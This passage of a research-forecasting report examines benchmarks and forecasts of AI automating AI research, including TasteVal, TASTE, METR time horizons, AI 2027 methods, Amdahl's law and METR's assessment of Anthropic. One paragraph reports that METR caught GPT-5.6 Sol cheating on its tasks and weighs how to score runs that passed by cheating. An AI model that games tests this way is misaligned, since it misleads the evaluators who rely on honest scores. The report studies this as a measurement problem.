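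The eight tasks include preparing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times per task. They also had at least two human experts attempt each task with the same Coder and limits, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

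The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier for that run is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and about every 3.0 months after that (95% range 1.7 to 5.0).

At that later rate, the multiplier would grow about eightfold in nine months, or about 3.5-fold at the slow end of the range. Since the Coder stayed the same, better coding and debugging by the Researcher can't directly explain this growth, so the 2026 gains did not come only from better execution. A Researcher that understands code better may still give clearer instructions, but automated monitors checked its messages to keep the two roles separate.

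Final scores rose more slowly and did not accelerate. Each model's gain over a naive solution, relative to the expert's gain, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, which is an increase of about 50% over nine months. The two measures can differ because progress within a run usually slows down. If the expert gained very little in the last 20 hours, a model with slightly better experiments could match the expert's final score in half the time. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result, and most of it might not show up in an end-to-end benchmark that records only the final score.

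TasteVal covers a favourable kind of research, in which the problem is fixed, the score is clear and feedback arrives quickly. It has only eight tasks, which is why the range around Opus 5.5's multiplier is so wide. A model can also do well on it by choosing good experiments within a problem, even if it can't judge which problems are worth working on.

### Judging and proposing research ideas

Models have a weaker record when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether models can tell which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark keeps only labels they felt strongly confident about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for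 a human researcher.

Random guessing would average 50%, and would reach 60%, or about 55 of the 92 pairs, about 4% of the time. The result is weak evidence that the model can judge proposals at all, but good evidence that people judge them better. One model's score isn't enough to tell whether this kind of judgment is improving.

TASTE and TasteVal measure different things. A Researcher in TasteVal sees the results of each experiment before choosing the next, while a model taking TASTE sees only the proposals. TASTE also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, although nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Baig and colleagues built TASTE because judgments about research ideas are hard to verify, which also makes it harder to train models to make them well. The difference between the TASTE and TasteVal results fits the NeurIPS runs, where agents struggled most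 without a clear measure of success.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) used published research as the standard instead. Six models read scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, which the test compared with papers published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them rated the ones that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that the models were not finding good ideas that people had missed. The AI proposals trailed the real papers most on expected success and least on presentation. The six models belong to one period, so the result shows a weakness but not whether it has changed over time.

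New methods were also rare in the finished work that the Meituan team examined. Among 252 solutions, each the best of three by one model on one task, the team found three with an idea that clearly went beyond established approaches. Agents can evidently improve their scores a great deal without inventing methods. Most of the tasks reward speed or accuracy, so an agent had little reason to prefer a new method to a combination of known ones.

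### Before and after December 2025

Running and repairing experiments probably supplied the largest part of the end-to-end gain up to late 2025, although we can't calculate a precise share from the available scores. In 2024, agents often failed before they had any results to interpret. GPT-4o got stuck installing software on CORE-Bench, and o1 met only 4.5% of PaperBench's execution items. Scores for running research code then rose much faster than scores for writing short pieces of it, and harnesses that allowed repairs multiplied success rates. Experiment design improved slowly over the same period, with TasteVal's multiplier doubling only every 14 months.

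It is unclear which stage contributed most to the 2026 gains. Debugging continued to improve, and a score of 78% on OpenAI's research bugs leaves room for further improvement. But execution scores were already close to the maximum on the Meituan team's tasks, while models became much better at choosing the next experiment when they had a clear score to guide them. There is only weak evidence that their judgment improved without such a score, so "better design" should mean only better use of feedback on a problem someone else has defined.

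Testers could measure how much execution contributed by reversing Jaffe and Sherburn's method. They would keep the Researcher fixed and vary the Coder among models from 2024, 2025 and 2026. Testing every Researcher with every Coder would also show how much of the gain depends on improving both at once.

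## What does the trend imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

The same two benchmark results can support forecasts four years apart, depending on whether the forecaster extrapolates the average item score or the full completion rate. On AstaBench's harder end-to-end tasks, the average item score rose from 68.2% for Panda to 81.6% for Qiushi Engine about eleven months later, while full completion rose from about 3% to 10%. If the milestone is an agent that fully completes half of the tasks, the pⁿ formula, with 12.7 rubric items per task, gives a required average score of about 95%.

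| What the forecaster extends | Change per interval | Intervals still needed | Date, counting from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, in a straight line | +13.4 points | 1.0 | August 2027 |
| Average score, in log-odds | +0.73 | 1.9 | June 2028 |
| Full completion, in a straight line | +7.5 points | 5.3 | August 2031 |

The forecast depends as much on the assumed shape of the curve as on the choice of score. Full completion quadrupled between the two results. If it kept quadrupling every interval, it would pass 50% in 1.2 intervals, only slightly later than the first row's estimate. The last row's estimate may be too late, because under the formula full completion should speed up as the average score rises. Scores usually rise more slowly as they approach 100%, so the first row's estimate may be too early.

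These are sensitivity calculations, not forecasts. The two agents used different models and harnesses, and full completion rose from one task to four. The dates also depend on the choice of judge, since with Panda's regraded score of 56.5%, the first row falls to half an interval and the second to 1.1. One more result, an interval later, should be enough to rule out either the fastest path or the slowest, because the three rows imply about 21, 11 and 7 complete tasks out of 40 by then.

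### Extending time horizons

Many forecasts instead use the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon is therefore a kind of end-to-end score that already reflects how errors compound over a long task, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose a number of steps.

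Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around October 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, which METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would not reach a working year until mid-2030.

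The measurements behind these dates are rough, especially for long tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. But errors in the human times have only a modest effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift the dates by only about four months.

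A second problem affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. A tenfold increase in time horizon is therefore much easier from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models had passed the easier range by March 2025.

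Single estimates can also mislead people who know the data well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original prediction, but it comes from different tasks.

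Cheating is harder to correct for. METR detected cheating in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made that model's time horizon unreliable. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. Suppose that of 100 runs, 55 succeed honestly, 25 fail and 20 pass by cheating. The success rate is 75% if METR counts the cheats as passes, 55% if it counts them as failures and 69% if it excludes them. No option is clearly right, since a model that cheated on a task might also have managed it honestly. If models cheat most on long tasks, where honest success is hardest, the scoring choice affects the part of the curve that determines the time horizon.

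Even if the horizon were measured perfectly, forecasters would still need to know how long it must be for an AI to automate coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought this would require, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At the current doubling time, that change brings the forecast forward by less than six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the more serious possibility that no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

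The doubt is reasonable because METR's tasks leave out much of what researchers do. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

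METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters can't extrapolate from zero useful designs, because a model just below the required standard would produce the same result as one that is years away from it. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the result is not evidence that progress on judgment has stopped.

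### Adding time for what benchmarks omit

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* tries to account for the missing work explicitly. It accompanies a scenario of AI development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates the trend in time horizons. In the other, "benchmarks and gaps", the forecasters first forecast when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. They then list the differences between an AI that has saturated RE-Bench and one that can handle real work at a leading company, estimate how long each will take to overcome, and add the times.

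This includes the gap between a benchmark and the whole job in the forecast, and readers can dispute each entry. But the estimates are guesses, and the totals of the median estimates from the three sets of forecasters differ by a factor of 2.5. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* accepts the RE-Bench step, taking a score of 1.5 to mean that an AI matches the best human on those tasks, but forecasts a longer time from there to a superhuman coder.

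*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the method itself, arguing that people are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires and so discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones on their list. A reply in the same discussion argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job. Results on research benchmarks support the objection, since agents' poor choice of experiments became obvious only once they could get their code to work. But the quick rise in PostTrainBench scores shows that a newly discovered gap need not take long to close.

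In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues adopted a method that does not use the list. They estimate how much AI speeds up coding at leading companies, then assume that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

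Raising the final speed-up from 20 to 32 delays that date by less than four months. The starting value matters much more. Starting from 1.04, the speed-up found in a METR study that Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, moves the date to spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, moves it to mid-2027. The method measures the effect on actual work, including parts that no benchmark covers, but much of the evidence comes from people's own estimates of how much faster they work, which are probably too high.

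### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

Bottleneck arguments focus on the work that AI does not speed up. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of parallel computers. For example, if AI makes 80% of a 100-day research project ten times faster, the unchanged part still takes 20 days and the rest takes 8, so the project finishes in 28 days, about 3.6 times faster.

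| Share of the work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The table shows why high component scores can coexist with modest overall acceleration. If 80% of the work is accelerated, going from ten times faster to instant raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 5. At ten times faster, the unchanged 20% already takes up 71% of the project's time, and any speed-up beyond 5 has to come from shortening that part. In research, it might include choosing the question, waiting for experiments to run and deciding whether to trust the results.

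The same law shows that research can speed up long before AI can do all of it. Doing 56% of the work ten times faster would double the pace. People can do the steps that AI can't, so a failed step that makes an agent fail a whole benchmark task may delay a research team by only an hour.

Suppose an experiment takes a researcher 40 hours. An agent attempts it first and succeeds completely one time in ten, and the researcher spends four hours checking each attempt. If the other nine attempts are worthless, the average experiment still takes 40 hours, so the agent saves no time. If each failed attempt leaves only ten hours of work to finish, the average falls to 13 hours, about three times faster, although the agent's rate of complete success is the same. Component scores are therefore a better guide to how much AI helps researchers now, provided the errors are easy to find and fix, while end-to-end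 scores are a better guide to when a company could do without the researchers. A flawed experiment that looks correct can waste more time than the agent saved, so good judgment about results matters both for helping researchers and for replacing them.

Amdahl's law is also an imperfect model of research because it assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. A team that can produce code with little effort can run more small experiments instead of thinking for longer about one large one. Choosing experiments better can also reduce the computing needed, as it did in TasteVal. But faster work can create new work, such as reviewing the additional code and results. The 20% in the example could therefore shrink or grow.

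### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence of how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

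Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). The index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

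The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' results alone could reflect a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace. The newer internal models' results make that explanation much less plausible.

The acceleration is more certain than AI's role in causing it. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers, so readers cannot check part of METR's reasoning.

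The words "well-specified tasks" matter most for the gap between component and end-to-end scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. A benchmark index could rise twice as fast while models' judgment about open-ended research improved at the old rate. But the index measures the models that Anthropic's research produces, so if AI helped to produce better models faster, it sped up a real research process, including whatever parts people still do.

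That makes the result informative about partial automation, and forecasters had not expected it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply AI was making research run 1.7 times faster, five months ahead of the same scenario. If both comparisons are right, AI sped up research at a lower level of measured ability than the scenario assumed.

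### How much faster researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' own work.

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Researchers work on the algorithms, so if compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past growth, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

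Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. This step gives a range of 4 to 9. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour over time. Cotra arrives at a very uncertain figure of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

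By Amdahl's law, researchers can work ten times faster overall only if AI removes at least 90% of the time their work used to take. Agents that choose weak experiments and defend bad results could still achieve this only if such decisions took up less than a tenth of researchers' time, or if many experiments that each use little compute could replace some of the judgment. Otherwise, either Cotra's estimate is too high or the internal models have better judgment than the public ones tested so far. The square-root step is also a strong assumption. If labour matters more than compute, a smaller speed-up would produce the same progress.

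In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) assesses two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. Davidson considers the evidence strong that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of computing. A doubling from extra labour shows that computing for experiments does not yet set a tight limit, but it could do so later. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to discover them. METR foresaw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

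### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains the increase. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic first wrote that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

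The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and other forecasters should not count it as a separate measurement of how much AI has already sped up research. METR had gone further in one respect, judging it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

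In July, OpenAI found that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement. This does not conflict with Anthropic's conclusion, because Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of research, which partial automation can raise, while OpenAI's concerns whether a model can do a research engineer's whole job.

### Shorter and longer forecasts

METR's assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Under the group's previous model, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4% chance. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

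One of those methods extends "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, in a straight line. In the version of their full model that matches METR's findings, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That level is inferred from how fast progress seems to be. Claude Fable 5's weak result on TASTE suggests that it may be too high, at least for public models, although TASTE covers only the ranking of written proposals.

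Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reasons are METR's assessment and rapid progress in fields where computers can check the answers.

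This argument requires either that much of AI research is checkable too, or that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to the rest. The first has support, since training a model to a higher score gives clear feedback, and on such tasks the best models of 2026 chose experiments at least as well as experts. The second has less support, given the rejected NeurIPS papers and the evaluations that METR's staff found useless. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts part of the objection, conceding to a sceptical reader that current models lack basic learning abilities and are therefore less productive at work. The forecast therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs, or on AI helping to supply the missing abilities.

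The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Erdil gave a probability of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is not directly comparable with Patel's date for AI research because full automation covers far more kinds of work. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which suggests how much physical work would still remain to be automated.

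A median of 2040 fits the rapid growth of time horizons only if some of the work that current scores omit takes much longer to automate than the work they include, or if something else slows progress. The record of newly discovered gaps makes that possible, but agents have closed some of them quickly, which is a reason not to assume that each will take years. Erdil also gives the faster outcome a considerable probability, 20%, and Patel reports that both debaters thought preparing for either case mattered more than the difference in their probabilities.
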